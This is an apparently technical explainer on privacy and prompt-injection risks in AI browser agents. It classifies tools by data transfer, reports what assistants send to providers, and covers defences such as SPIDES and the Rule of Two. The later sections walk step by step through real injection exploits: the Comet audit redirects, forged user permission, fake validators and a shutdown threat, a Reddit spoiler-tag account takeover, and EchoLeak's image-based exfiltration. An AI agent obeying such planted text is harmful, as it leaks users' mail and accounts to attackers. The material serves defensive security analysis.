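| Interacting with a site that is not on the user's trusted list: open an address, go back, open a tab, click, answer a dialog, press a key, type and submit | Yes | No |
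| The same interactions with a site on the trusted list | Yes | Yes |
| Running code: evaluate a script in the page, run a Playwright program | Yes | Yes |

Seven of the sixteen tools don't belong to a single group in this table. The typing tool's group depends on whether it submits the text, and the tabs tool's group depends on whether it opens a new tab. For clicking, navigating and the other interactions, the group depends on the target site.

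The trusted list is a proxy for whether the user is logged in. The software can't easily observe this directly, because a session may start through another company's sign-on service, or related sites may share cookies. Zverev and colleagues assume that the user has accounts only on sites she has listed, and that she may be logged in on any of them. So a click in a listed shop counts as consequential even before she logs in, although it can't yet use her account.

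Some of the other assumptions are less cautious. Typing counts as sending because the page's scripts can read a field before anyone submits it. But the classification depends on the site doing nothing consequential before submission, and some settings pages save a choice as soon as the user makes it. The table also covers only the immediate target of an action. If a click in the shop triggers a script that contacts an advertiser, the browser's and the shop's own controls must handle the second request. Following a magic link to an unlisted site would count only as sending, even though it changes which account the browser is logged in to.

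The two properties cover only outgoing data. The observing tools have "no" in both columns, yet a page snapshot can make INJECTION and CTX_IN transfers. Zverev and colleagues handle incoming text separately by labeling parts of the page.

### Running code

The two tools that run code could have any of the effects above, because their code can fetch data from and interact with any site. Zverev and colleagues block both tools because the agent's software cannot determine the effects before the code runs. Marking all four transfers would be accurate but would give an engineer no way to tell a harmless call from a dangerous one.

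Playwright's *Code Execution* documentation warns that the `browser_run_code_unsafe` tool is "RCE-equivalent". RCE, or remote code execution, lets an outsider run programs on someone else's machine. Code given to the tool runs in the server process that controls the browser, outside any web page. In the documentation's examples, the tool counts the items on a to-do list, reads the total inside a payment frame, gives the browser a false location and reads the user's clipboard.

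The other tool, `browser_evaluate`, runs its script inside the page rather than in the server process, but the script can still press the page's buttons and send requests. Some scripts are harmless, such as the documentation's example that returns the page title. Blocking every script prevents these uses too, but it avoids the need to determine what each script will do.

Coding agents need such tools, although browser agents can often manage without them. A coding agent's main tool is the command line, which can read a credential file, download a program from an unknown source or upload a whole project. Because the tool's name gives so little information about what a command will do, an engineer may have to classify individual commands or limit what any command can reach.

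### Narrow and general tools

Suppose an email assistant has a tool that takes no arguments and lists the sender, subject and date of the last twenty messages. It makes INJECTION transfers, because outsiders write subject lines, and CTX_IN transfers, because the list is private. It can't make a REV_CTX_IN transfer as long as it leaves the mailbox unchanged, or a CTX_OUT transfer, because the model can't put anything into the request. An engineer can determine which of the four transfers the tool can make by reading its code. If the agent instead gets the list by clicking through the webmail page, all four are possible, and the software can't predict which will occur.

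A narrower output can remove another mark. If the tool returned only the number of unread messages, an outsider could change that number by sending mail but could not put a sentence into the chat context.

Narrow tools are easier to classify, but they are not always safer. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a survey of 177,436 public tools, gives the example of a tool that sends cryptocurrency. That tool has only one function, but it can lose the user's money. A tool that sends email is just as easy to classify, but it acts with the authority of the user's account (REV_CTX_IN) and can send anything in the chat context to an outside recipient (CTX_OUT).

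Jiang and colleagues propose that websites offer "web verbs", functions with stated inputs, outputs and behaviour. Their example for Google Maps takes a starting point and a destination and returns the travel time, distance and route. The function opens the site, types the two places and clicks on "Driving", as a browser agent would, but the agent calling it can choose only the two places. The function still makes a CTX_OUT transfer, since Google receives both places, but the engineer knows what data leaves and where it goes.

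Such functions are unlikely to replace clicking soon. Jiang and colleagues wrote them for more than ten websites and report success on all of the more than one hundred tasks they tried. They also note that public APIs often cover search and lookup but not the steps that finish a task. Cancelling a subscription, for example, may take a login, several pages of offers to stay and a final confirmation, all within one browser session. Until someone writes and maintains a function for those steps, an agent needs the general tools to complete them. Trail of Bits recommends one tool per service as a defence, but acknowledges that an agent might need dozens.

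Stein counts a tool as general if it gives access to an unconstrained environment, such as the web or a whole computer. General tools made up 14.3% of the tools surveyed but 45.4% of downloads. The download data cover about a fifth of the surveyed servers and count installations, not calls, so they are only a rough guide to how often tools are used.

Even the line between narrow and general is uncertain. Stein used a language model to sort the tools, and human experts agreed with it 72% of the time on whether a tool was general and 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action. The survey also gave every tool on a server the same label, so a tool that only closes a tab would count as general if it came with a set of browser tools.

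### Labels from the makers of tools

An engineer with hundreds of tools to classify might prefer to use labels from the tools' makers. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project, which maintains the tool standard of the same name, describes four such labels on its blog. They indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether an agent can safely repeat a call, and whether the tool interacts with an "open world" of outside parties.

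These labels correspond only loosely to the four transfers. The read-only label is closest to REV_CTX_IN, and the open-world label combines INJECTION and CTX_OUT. No label corresponds to CTX_IN, so a tool that reads private mail gets the same labels as one that reads a public file. One of the proposals open in March 2026, written by people at GitHub and OpenAI, would add labels for trust and sensitivity.

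A tool labeled read-only can still send data out. A developer might honestly apply the label to a tool that fetches URLs, since most fetches change nothing. The Model Context Protocol post gives the example of an agent's software skipping the confirmation dialog for tools with this label. Software that did so without also checking the open-world label would let data leave in a URL without asking the user.

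After a workshop with about 140 experts, NIST, the US standards institute, classified tools in *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* by how much they can write and whether they work in a trusted environment. It lists deep research, in which an agent searches the web at length, as read-only. The agent doesn't change the websites it reads, but each search can still send data out.

Few tools have these labels. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools, or about 18%. By default, the standard says software should assume that an unlabelled tool can make destructive changes and deal with outside parties, so for most tools an engineer has only this worst-case assumption. A label is also only a claim by the tool's maker, and a malicious maker can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files.

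Written descriptions help with some of the marks. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) tested a system that predicts a tool's risks from its description alone. Reviewers who inspected the source code judged that the system had correctly predicted where outside data came from for 93.7% of tools. They agreed less with its risk ratings once they had seen the code, because ordinary processing often removed an attacker's text. In 24 of the 38 tools examined for this effect, the code reduced outside content to identifiers, counts or status codes. The developers mostly hadn't intended this as a defence, so a later version could return the full text and restore the INJECTION mark without any change to the description.

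## What reaches the model's servers

A browser agent with a hosted model sends its chat context to another company's computers at every step. This happens even without an attacker, because the model needs the context to choose the next tool call.

Suppose the user in the running example gets her summary of the article and then asks the agent to copy a friend's address from an email into the shop's order form. The table lists what each call to the model contains if the agent's loop runs on her machine and reads pages as text.

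| The model's next step | New material in the prompt | Sent again |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the article | The developer's instructions, the tool definitions, her first request | Nothing |
| Write the summary | The article, the comments and anything else on the page, such as her name if she is logged in | All of the above |
| Open the mail site | The summary and her second request | All of the above |
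| Pick the right email | The inbox, with senders, subjects and previews | All of the above |
| Open the shop | The text of the friend's email | All of the above |
| Fill in the form | The order page, perhaps with her basket and saved card | All of the above |

By the last call, the provider has received the subject lines of unrelated emails and every reader's comment, though the shop needed only an address. None of these prompts contain the user's cookies, because the agent adds only the returned pages.

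Because each prompt begins with the previous one, a provider can save the results of processing the shared part and reuse them. This caching makes calls cheaper, but the provider still receives the text and has to keep data derived from it between calls. In Comet, the page text may need to leave the user's machine only once, because most of the chat context is already on Perplexity's servers.

### Text, screenshots and remote browsers

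Browser agents usually observe a page as an accessibility snapshot or a screenshot, as Zverev and colleagues explain. A snapshot can include text far below the visible part of the page. A screenshot typically covers only the visible part, but it includes photographs and embedded frames. Software can also remove a name from text more easily than from an image.

An agent that controls the whole desktop may also capture other programs' windows. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents, and only Anthropic's Claude Computer Use had that much control. It ran in a container that Anthropic supplies, which has its own desktop, so it could not capture the user's other windows.

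The provider can also fetch the page itself. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino et al., 2025) found that when a user asked for a summary, Perplexity's browser extension sent only the page's address, and Perplexity's server then requested the page. That server isn't logged in as the user, so it gets the public version, according to UC Davis' article on the study. This protects an inbox well, but it protects a document less well if anyone with the link can open it, because the server then needs only the address.

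Ukani and colleagues list ChatGPT Agent, Google's Project Mariner and Browserbase's Director among the products that run the entire browser remotely. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, OpenAI now offers both a built-in browser that runs inside the app and a cloud browser that runs remotely and can continue a task in the background. If a user signs in to her mail in a remote browser, the provider's machine holds her session cookie and receives whole pages, whether or not the model reads them. Ukani and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent kept cookies from one task to the next. Director also kept browser data, without telling users or giving them a way to delete it.

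Remote tools also change where an engineer can put a check. These tools send requests to websites from the provider's servers, so software on the user's machine can't inspect or block a CTX_OUT transfer in those requests.

### Memories, history and retention

The context can contain private data even if the agent hasn't opened a private page. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources of ChatGPT's memory, depending on the user's plan and region. OpenAI's servers already hold the past chats, so recalling one sends nothing new off the user's machine, but a data-flow map should still show old material entering the context.

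Browsing history, by contrast, may start out on the user's machine. According to Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice*, if a user asks the Firefox assistant to compare the black sneakers she looked at last week, it may search the titles and addresses in her history, open the matching pages in the background and add their content to the prompt. OpenAI's Codex extension for Chrome can also use her history, which may include activity from her other signed-in devices. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* states that the agent asks for this access each time and that users can't grant it permanently.

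According to the same page, OpenAI stores no separate, complete record of the agent's actions in Chrome, and it stores browser activity only when that activity becomes part of the context. This covers page text, screenshots, tool calls and summaries. The limit is useful for pages the user visits on her own, but it makes little difference for pages the agent works on, because the agent can't use a page without bringing it into the context.

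ChatGPT Atlas collected more if the user opted in to "browser memories". OpenAI's servers then summarised pages as she browsed, even if she asked the agent nothing. On its *ChatGPT Atlas* data-control page, OpenAI promised to delete the page content right after summarising it and to delete the filtered summaries within seven days. Users of macOS 26 could have the summaries made on their own device instead. These terms no longer apply, since OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as the day the browser would stop working, but they describe collection during ordinary browsing in unusual detail.

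Atlas's setting that allowed training on browsing content was off by default. But if a user allowed training on her chats, that permission included any web page she had attached to a chat in the sidebar. Keeping the browsing setting off therefore didn't exclude every page from training, and it didn't stop OpenAI from receiving pages.

Perplexity discloses in a July 2026 privacy notice that its Comet browser collects browsing history, local data and usage patterns, according to ConductAtlas, a site that logs changes to companies' terms. The company also says that passwords and card details stay on the device, according to TestingCatalog's *Comet update centralizes data controls with Privacy Snapshot*. Both statements can be true, because a password may remain in local storage while the text of the page it unlocks goes to the server.

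Retention periods can vary widely even within one product. Magic Mirror Security's *Claude Browser Assistant FAQs* gives a retention period for Claude for Chrome of about 30 days if the user declines to have her data used for training, and up to five years if she agrees. These figures are a security vendor's reading of Anthropic's terms, so they are weaker evidence than the terms themselves.

### What the assistants sent in tests

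Vendors' terms describe what a company permits itself to do. To find out what assistants actually send, Vekaria and colleagues installed ten popular AI extensions in Chrome, one at a time, and routed the traffic through a proxy that decrypted it. They tested each extension on ten public sites and ten private ones, such as a health portal, a mailbox and a tax site, for a total of 200 runs. In each run they asked for a summary of the page and then for a detail from it. The counts below are from the first version of the paper. The later, peer-reviewed version covers nine assistants and reports the same general pattern.

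Nine of the ten extensions sent the user's question to their makers' servers, which could then call a separate company's model. The "third-party servers" zone may therefore include servers run by two companies with different terms. The tenth extension sent questions directly to ChatGPT through the user's account.

The extensions collected very different amounts of page data. Harpa collected the full page on all 20 sites, including health records and private messages, while TinaMind captured only part of what was visible on the screen. Only Merlin collected what the user had typed into forms, including a Social Security number on a US tax refund page. Two extensions stored the user's entire chat history in the browser and sent it with every new question.

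Some of this data transfer is unavoidable, since an assistant with a remote model can't summarise a page without sending it to the server. Sending form entries and years-old chats is harder to justify. But in the tests, none of the ten assistants monitored scrolling or clicks unless the user was using them, although some ran automatically when the user searched Google. Wiseone asked for consent on each new site.

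These results date from early 2025, and Vekaria and colleagues tested only one site of each kind. The extensions they tested mainly answered questions about pages, whereas an agent that clicks through a task reads many more pages. Results for one product also may not apply to another from the same company. Perplexity's extension was the most private in the study because it fetched pages without the user's login, but Perplexity's Comet can read logged-in pages, including the Gmail inbox in Trail of Bits' audit.

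The assistant's maker may also pass data to companies not involved in running the model. In the extension study, Merlin sent users' questions to Google Analytics, a service that measures website traffic. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) examined the websites of 20 chatbots for such leaks. PPC Land's *Your AI chatbot may be sharing your prompts with ad networks* reports that 17 of them shared information with at least one third party during a single ordinary chat. Three sent readable conversation text to Microsoft Clarity, which records visits to a site for its owner to replay. The tests used Chrome, which lacks the tracking protection of Safari and Firefox. They didn't include browser agents, so the figures don't measure how often agents leak data this way, but an agent whose chat panel is a web page could carry the same trackers.

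Plaintiffs in a proposed class action allege that trackers on Perplexity's home page gave Meta and Google full access to users' conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Machine Accused of Sharing Data With Meta, Google* (2026). Perplexity states in its July 2026 privacy notice that it does not send queries or conversations to advertisers, according to ConductAtlas.

### Whether to trust the provider

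Trail of Bits writes that data sent to third-party servers "leaves the user's control entirely". In SPIDES, a defence for browser agents, Zverev and colleagues list the model and its provider among the trusted parties. Whether a design trusts them determines what an engineer can prove about the agent.

If the provider is trustworthy, it becomes possible to prove guarantees about the agent's interactions with websites. SPIDES aims to guarantee that, unless the user approves an exception, the agent sends confidential data only to sites allowed to have it and outsiders' text never influences a consequential action. The guarantee doesn't require the model to resist prompt injection. Zverev and colleagues assume that an attacker chooses the model's reply whenever its input contains untrusted content, and they use ordinary software to check the resulting action.

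They do need unaltered replies when the input is clean. In that case, the software lets the agent click in the shop without asking the user, so a malicious provider could place an order by altering a reply.

The guarantee also doesn't cover what the provider learns. SPIDES gives each piece of data a set of permitted readers *R*, where

*R* ⊆ {user} ∪ *O*

and *O* is the set of web origins. In one example, a shop's page shows the last digits of a saved card, with the user and the shop as the permitted readers. SPIDES first replaces the digits with a placeholder. The agent can then reveal them to its main model or pass them to a quarantined model, which has no tools. In both cases a model receives the digits, although its provider isn't in *R*. The agent can obey every rule about readers while the provider stores the card details.

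If the provider is not trustworthy, an engineer can prove much less about an agent that uses a hosted model. She can show that data never reaches the provider if the software never puts it in a prompt. Once the inbox is in the prompt, no check on the user's machine can limit what the provider does with it, and the user can't verify that the provider follows its retention terms. Trail of Bits doesn't apply its stricter assumption to all of its own proposals. Its suggested origin rules restrict the tools that make web requests but not the calls to the model.

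Someone whose main worry is a malicious comment under an article can reasonably trust the provider, but a law firm that has promised to keep its clients' files in-house can't. Drawing the provider as a separate zone works for both, because the map then shows data going to the provider and the engineer can state whether she accepts that.

### Ways to send less

Running the model on the user's machine avoids sending the model's input to a provider. Few products allowed this in 2025. Of the eight agents that Ukani and colleagues tested, only Browser Use could work with a local model. A model that fits on a laptop is usually less capable than a hosted one. Even with a local model, websites and search engines receive whatever the agent types into them, and the browser's maker may collect data in other ways. Atlas, for example, sent diagnostic logs by default, under a setting separate from those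 for memories and training.

Redaction has to remove sensitive details from the prompt before it is sent to the model's servers. Atlas had filters that kept bank account numbers, medical records and similar data out of its stored memories, but in its standard mode OpenAI's servers had already received the page containing those details when they summarized it.

Local software could put a placeholder for the delivery address in the prompt and insert the real address when the agent fills in the form, so the shop would get the address without the provider seeing it. This works if the agent only has to copy the address, but the model couldn't use it to decide, say, whether the shop delivers there. SPIDES already uses placeholders, so an engineer who distrusts the provider could also run SPIDES's quarantined model locally.

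Any automatic filter will miss some sensitive information, as Perplexity's Hybrid Compute classifier does, and the text around a removed name may still identify the person. Less evidence exists on how people cope with such tools. *PrivWeb* (2025), which proposes privacy protection for web agents, tested its system with 14 people, too few to estimate how often users would let sensitive information through.

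An agent can send less data to the model without performing worse. *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the web*, daily.dev's summary of a study by Brave researchers, reports that success rates rose by up to 17.9% when the researchers removed data irrelevant to the task from agents' inputs. The study's 1,080 runs covered only two shopping sites and used models that are now old.

Hardware-protected servers run the model in a data centre but are designed to stop their operators from reading the prompts. The processor encrypts the model's memory and signs a statement listing the software loaded on the server. The user's browser compares this statement with a published list of approved software, then encrypts the prompt so that only that server can read it. OpenAI's pages on the Codex extension and Atlas describe no such check.

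The signed statement identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. If the approved program writes prompts to a log, the hardware check will still succeed, so independent experts need to inspect the code. The user also has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have extracted secrets from protected chips by measuring side effects such as timing. The protection does not extend to the agent's tools, so a web search from the protected server still sends its query to the search company.

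## How transfers combine into attacks

An attacker needs the agent to make several transfers in one conversation. Reading a stranger's comment, opening the user's inbox, or loading a web address does no damage by itself. Trail of Bits builds its attacks from combinations of the four transfers, and the damage depends on which ones the attacker can trigger.

| Transfers | Result | Trail of Bits demonstrations |
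|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | The user gets a false answer | False claims from a gist and a PDF |
| INJECTION and CTX_OUT | An outsider gets the contents of the chat | Chat leak, leak through a direct message |
| INJECTION, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT | An outsider gets private data from a logged-in site | Cross-site leak, location from search results |
| INJECTION and REV_CTX_IN | The user's accounts or browser change | Silent login, polluted history |

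The rows follow Trail of Bits' labels, which omit CTX_IN for the direct-message leak even though the agent also collects private data from the user's account. Every row includes INJECTION because the attacker can steer the agent only through text that it reads. An agent can also leak data by mistake, without an outsider choosing what it leaks, as when it copies a framed page into the outer page's text box.

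Hostile text must reach the agent before the tool call it steers, and private data must reach the agent before the request that sends the data out, but the text and the data can arrive in either order. Suppose a user asks about her mail in the morning and about an article in the afternoon, in the same chat. Her mail is already in the context when the agent reads a hostile comment on the article, so the attacker needs only INJECTION and CTX_OUT to steal the mail. The second row of the table can therefore be as serious as the third.

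OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes similar reasoning, which it calls source-sink analysis. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, such as a request that sends data to a third party. A system can have both without an attack succeeding, because the model must also follow the hostile text and often doesn't.

### The demonstrations as paths

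To produce the false answers, Trail of Bits wrote text that posed as a company policy and gave the agent invented facts to prefer over outside sources. The agent then claimed that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. In another version, it recommended a fictitious company that supposedly cut the cost of training AI by a factor of 100. The Gagarin text also included a harmless description of a document about butterflies for the agent to display if the user asked for a summary, which would have reassured a user who had grown suspicious.

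The path runs from the external network through the chat context to the user's screen. No tool sends anything out or changes an account, so checks on outgoing requests and purchases can't stop the attack.

In the chat leak, the path also leads back to the external network. Instructions in a gist led the agent to put the user's name into a web address and open that address without mentioning them.

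The cross-site leak adds a branch from a site where the user is logged in. The agent loaded a page of that site, found the user's name in the greeting and sent it out as part of a Wikipedia address, using the name lookup described earlier. This worked because the browser attached the user's cookies to the agent's requests. The same method could leak more sensitive data, such as an account number.

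The attack on the user's location follows the same path, and here the site that has information about her is a search engine. The engine personalises its results for nearby restaurants, so they contain private information even though the query doesn't. The agent worked out her city from the results and put it into a URL on the attacker's server. An engineer who had marked web search only as a source of public text would have missed the CTX_IN transfer.

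The direct-message attack can begin and end on Instagram, so confining the agent to that site would not have stopped it. Trail of Bits warns that any site that displays other people's content, including Slack, LinkedIn and Wikipedia, has the same weakness.

In the silent login attack, data passes from the external network through the chat context to a browsing origin. The agent sends no private data, but the user may later send some herself. A check on the agent's outgoing requests wouldn't detect this because the agent is no longer involved.

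Polluting the browsing history takes a similar path but ends in the browser profile. Trail of Bits gives the example of filling it with illegal content. In principle, an attacker could also use the saved page titles to prepare a second attack. REV_CTX_IN in one chat would then become INJECTION in a later chat, when the agent searches the history.

The four classes don't cover the danger of outdated browser software. According to Trail of Bits, many agentic browsers use versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. An attacker who can steer the agent to a chosen page could use that page to exploit a known flaw and take over the whole browser. The browser's boundaries between sites would then offer little protection.

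### The Comet audit

Trail of Bits tested Comet in April 2025, before its launch, and published the results in February 2026. Comet's assistant worked from a sidebar, where it could read the open page and the browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would. The auditors developed five exploits. In each, a user asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled, and the user's Gmail messages ended up on the attacker's server.

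The simplest exploit used the fragments of text mentioned earlier:

1. The agent reads the attacker's page, which brings the attacker's instructions into the chat context (INJECTION). They claim that the full article is split into fragments at other addresses on the same site.
2. The agent requests the first fragment. The attacker's server replies with a redirect, a standard response that sends a browser to a different address. This one leads to Gmail.
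3. The browser follows the redirect and attaches the user's Gmail cookie. Gmail returns her mail, and the agent treats it as part of the article (CTX_IN).
4. The agent opens another address on the attacker's site to combine the fragments. The address includes the collected text, so the attacker's server receives the mail (CTX_OUT).

The instructions didn't need to mention Gmail. A filter that searched the page for requests for private data would have found only a request to fetch more pages from the same site. The attacker's server chose the real destination after the agent had decided to make the request, so the agent read the user's mail instead.

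The same-origin policy would have stopped a script on the attacker's page from reading Gmail's reply, but it doesn't govern the agent.

Checking the address again after a redirect would expose the move to Gmail, but one of the other exploits didn't depend on a redirect. Its first page contained a forged message in which the user said she had asked for a summary of the wrong page and authorised the agent to share her personal data with the attacker's site. Instructions on a second page then sent the agent to Gmail openly. The forgery worked because the agent acted on a claim of permission from an untrusted page.

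Two exploits were disguised as security measures. In one, instructions on a web page told the agent to copy text from an "abuse detection page" to prove that it was not misusing the site. According to the page, the data would be discarded, and refusing would lead to a 24-hour lockout. The other exploit sent the current page and the user's mail to a fake validator, which returned a result of "safe" with 98% confidence. A user who saw that result might have mistaken the theft for a successful security check.

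The remaining exploit added a warning that the agent would be shut down if it failed to assemble the fragments. The warning worked when the auditors accidentally misspelled several words, but when they corrected the spelling, the agent recognised it as fraudulent and ignored it. The reason is unclear, but the result suggests that a defence that stops one wording may fail against a worse-written one. The audit post gives no success rates, so it shows that these paths existed but not how reliably an attacker could use them.

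Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, credits the audit with helping the company to "identify and close these gaps before launch". But in July 2025, Chaikin and Sahib found another path of the same kind in Comet. They put instructions in a Reddit comment, behind a tag that hides spoilers. When a user asked for a summary of the page, the agent took these steps:

- It read her email address from her Perplexity account page.
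- It requested a one-time login code for that account.
- It read the code in her Gmail.
- It posted the address and the code as a reply to the comment.

The attacker could then take over her Perplexity account. Perplexity made a fix within two days, but it was incomplete. A later fix seemed to work in mid-August, but further tests after Chaikin and Sahib published their post showed that the problem remained. They work for a competitor, but their account includes a demonstration and a dated record of the fixes.

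The Reddit reply is REV_CTX_IN because the agent posted it under the user's account, and also CTX_OUT because outsiders can read it. The agent sent the stolen data to the site the user was already visiting.

### Why blocking unknown addresses is not enough

An agent that can't contact unfamiliar addresses can't send data straight to an attacker's server, but CTX_OUT may still be possible through a permitted service. The attacker only needs to observe something that the agent's behaviour affects. The Reddit reply, the Wikipedia lookup and the unusual search terms all used well-known sites.

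OpenAI points out that many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link can start at a domain on the trusted list and end at an attacker's. A check of the first domain alone would miss this. Strict lists also produce frequent warnings, which users may learn to click through.

Data can leave without a tool call. Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch linked pages to show previews of them. The security company PromptArmor warns that an attacker can get an agent to reply with a link that contains private data and points to the attacker's server. The app then sends the data to that server when it fetches the page, before the user clicks anything. A check on the agent's browsing tools would miss this request because the messaging app makes it.

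OpenAI checks whether the exact address an agent is about to load is already known to be public, instead of whether the site is trustworthy. A separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations or accounts, records addresses it finds on the public web. The agent can load these addresses automatically. For any other address, the software warns the user or tells the agent to try a different site. OpenAI reasons that an address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain this user's data.

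OpenAI claims only that the check prevents quiet leaks through the address itself. In principle, the choice between public addresses also carries information. If an attacker can see which of *N* addresses the agent opened, the choice reveals up to log₂ *N* bits. With 1,024 addresses, that is at most 10 bits, too little to transmit an email but possibly enough to identify the user's bank from a list. More requests could reveal more. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* says the check has made attacks more complex but hasn't solved the problem.

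Vendors have usually responded to reported leaks by closing the specific outward channel involved. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists fourteen cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and others. He calls the possible channels "almost limitless", since loading an image or offering the user a link can be enough. Closing a known channel is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that CTX_OUT is absent.

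### EchoLeak

Through EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw mentioned earlier, an unopened email could lead the assistant to leak confidential data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the account of Aim Labs, the research team that discovered the flaw.

To answer a question, Copilot searches the user's mailbox, files and Teams chats for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The attacker therefore had to send an email that Copilot would retrieve. Aim Labs wrote a long email covering many ordinary office topics, so that some part of it would match a wide range of questions. When a part matched, Copilot added the attacker's text to the chat context (INJECTION). Copilot itself made the CTX_IN transfer by retrieving internal documents for the user's question, as it was designed to do.

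Microsoft had several controls on this path. A classifier checked for prompt injection but missed the email because it read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Another control removed external links from Copilot's answers but missed links written in a less common notation.

Aim Labs first used this gap to produce a link that the user would have to click. It then switched to an image, because browsers load images automatically. Copilot put the private data into the image's address. Microsoft's content security policy, a list of the domains from which the page may load images, blocked requests to the attacker's server. But the list included a Teams service that would fetch any address it was given. The browser requested the image through that service, which passed the data to the attacker's server.

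The full path runs from the external network through the mailbox to the chat context, then through the displayed answer and a Microsoft server back to the external network. The data leaked when the browser displayed the answer. No tool call carried it out, and Copilot could not send email. An engineer who marked the transfers for each of Copilot's tools would have found no CTX_OUT, so the map also needs to include whatever displays the agent's output.

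According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being used to steal data from a production system, and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. That seems too strong, given Willison's list of earlier working attacks on products. Ravia makes the narrower claim that earlier attacks needed the user to point the assistant at a hostile source, or severely limited what the attacker could take. EchoLeak still needed the user to ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email, but didn't need them to open it or click a link.

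Ravia calls the central fault an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source directs the model to trusted data without the user's consent. In zone terms, INJECTION determined what happened to the results of CTX_IN. Aim Labs stands to gain from the new category because it sells protection against such violations, but the description fits the attack.

### How far the comparison with web attacks holds

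Trail of Bits compares the false answers and the chat leak to reflected cross-site scripting, in which a malicious link carries a script into a page. It compares the Instagram attack to persistent cross-site scripting, in which the attacker stores the script on a trusted site and waits for visitors. Both comparisons help web developers find entry points, because an agent can pick up hostile instructions in the same places where a site displays other people's text.

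The attack is compared to request forgery because the site accepts the user's cookies in both. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states more generally that a valid credential may allow access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised.

Trail of Bits's cross-site leak gives an attacker more than request forgery does, because the agent can read the site's reply and send it to the attacker. Trail of Bits calls the two "functionally identical", but the silent login is closer to request forgery, since the attacker only changes which account the browser uses.

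The standard defences carry over to agents less well than the attacks do. Many sites stop request forgery by putting a secret value in their forms and rejecting any submission without it. A page on another site can't read the value, so it can't forge a complete request. But an agent following an attacker's instructions opens the real form and submits it with the secret value included, so the site accepts the request.

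Escaping reliably prevents cross-site scripting, but there is no reliable equivalent for prompts. David C warns that blocking known phrases is a poor substitute because attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. The EchoLeak email worked without any suspicious phrases.

OpenAI reports that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible requests. It gives the example of an email about staff restructuring that mixes ordinary office tasks with a request to submit an employee's details to an outside address. Recognising such an email as an attack can require knowing whether the company has that procedure, which a filter cannot determine from the text alone. Escaping, by contrast, does not depend on judging the writer's intentions.

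### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two simpler rules also focus on combinations but don't require a map of zones. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, which correspond to CTX_IN, INJECTION and CTX_OUT. He advises people who put together their own sets of tools to avoid this combination. That can be difficult because even a single tool server may provide all three. His example is a GitHub server that could read public issues written by strangers, access private repositories and publish data in pull requests (proposed changes to a project).

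Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties within one context window, the agent requires supervision, such as a person's approval. Property C combines REV_CTX_IN with CTX_OUT, so the rule can cover attacks that change an account without stealing anything. Willison welcomed this addition in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) because his own rule addresses only data theft.

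Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that could forward private mail to an attacker. A developer can remove A by letting the assistant process mail only from trusted senders. They can remove B by running it without access to sensitive data or systems, as in a test environment. They can limit C by restricting new messages to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft.

An agent may also change properties during a session. For example, it could search the web, then lose the ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because hostile text from the web may remain in the chat context.

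| Attack | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | Misses it | Misses it; Meta lists misinformation among the rule's limits |
| Chat leak | Covers it if the chat contains private data | Covers it if the chat contains private data |
| Cross-site leak, location from search, direct message, Comet audit | Covers them | Covers them |
| Silent login, polluted history | Misses them, because the agent sends no private data out | Covers them if the user's browser counts as a sensitive system |
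| Reddit reply | Covers it if a post on a familiar site counts as external communication | Covers it, because posting changes state |
| EchoLeak | Covers it if displaying an answer counts as external communication | Covers it on the same condition |

A developer is most likely to go wrong in judging the conditions in the table. Someone reviewing Copilot before January 2025 could have noted that it read outsiders' emails and private files but had no tool for sending anything, and concluded that it had only A and B and satisfied the Rule of Two. The rule was sound, but the reviewer needed to know that an image in an answer can send data out. Tracing the path from the answer to the browser would have led the reviewer to ask whether it could.

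Property B also has to cover more than secrets. An agent without private data can still do harm if it reads a hostile page and then deletes a shared file. Meta's wording covers this case if the file store counts as a sensitive system. The wording doesn't cover everything an agent might do with only A and C, and Meta lists spreading spam among the risks that need other protection.

For an agent in a logged-in browser, both rules flag almost every useful task. Copying an address from an email into a shop's form involves text from strangers, private data and a change on another site, so the Rule of Two requires approval each time. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. Neither rule distinguishes the shop, which needs the address, from an unrelated site, so the developer has to write that distinction into the approval step or a separate policy.

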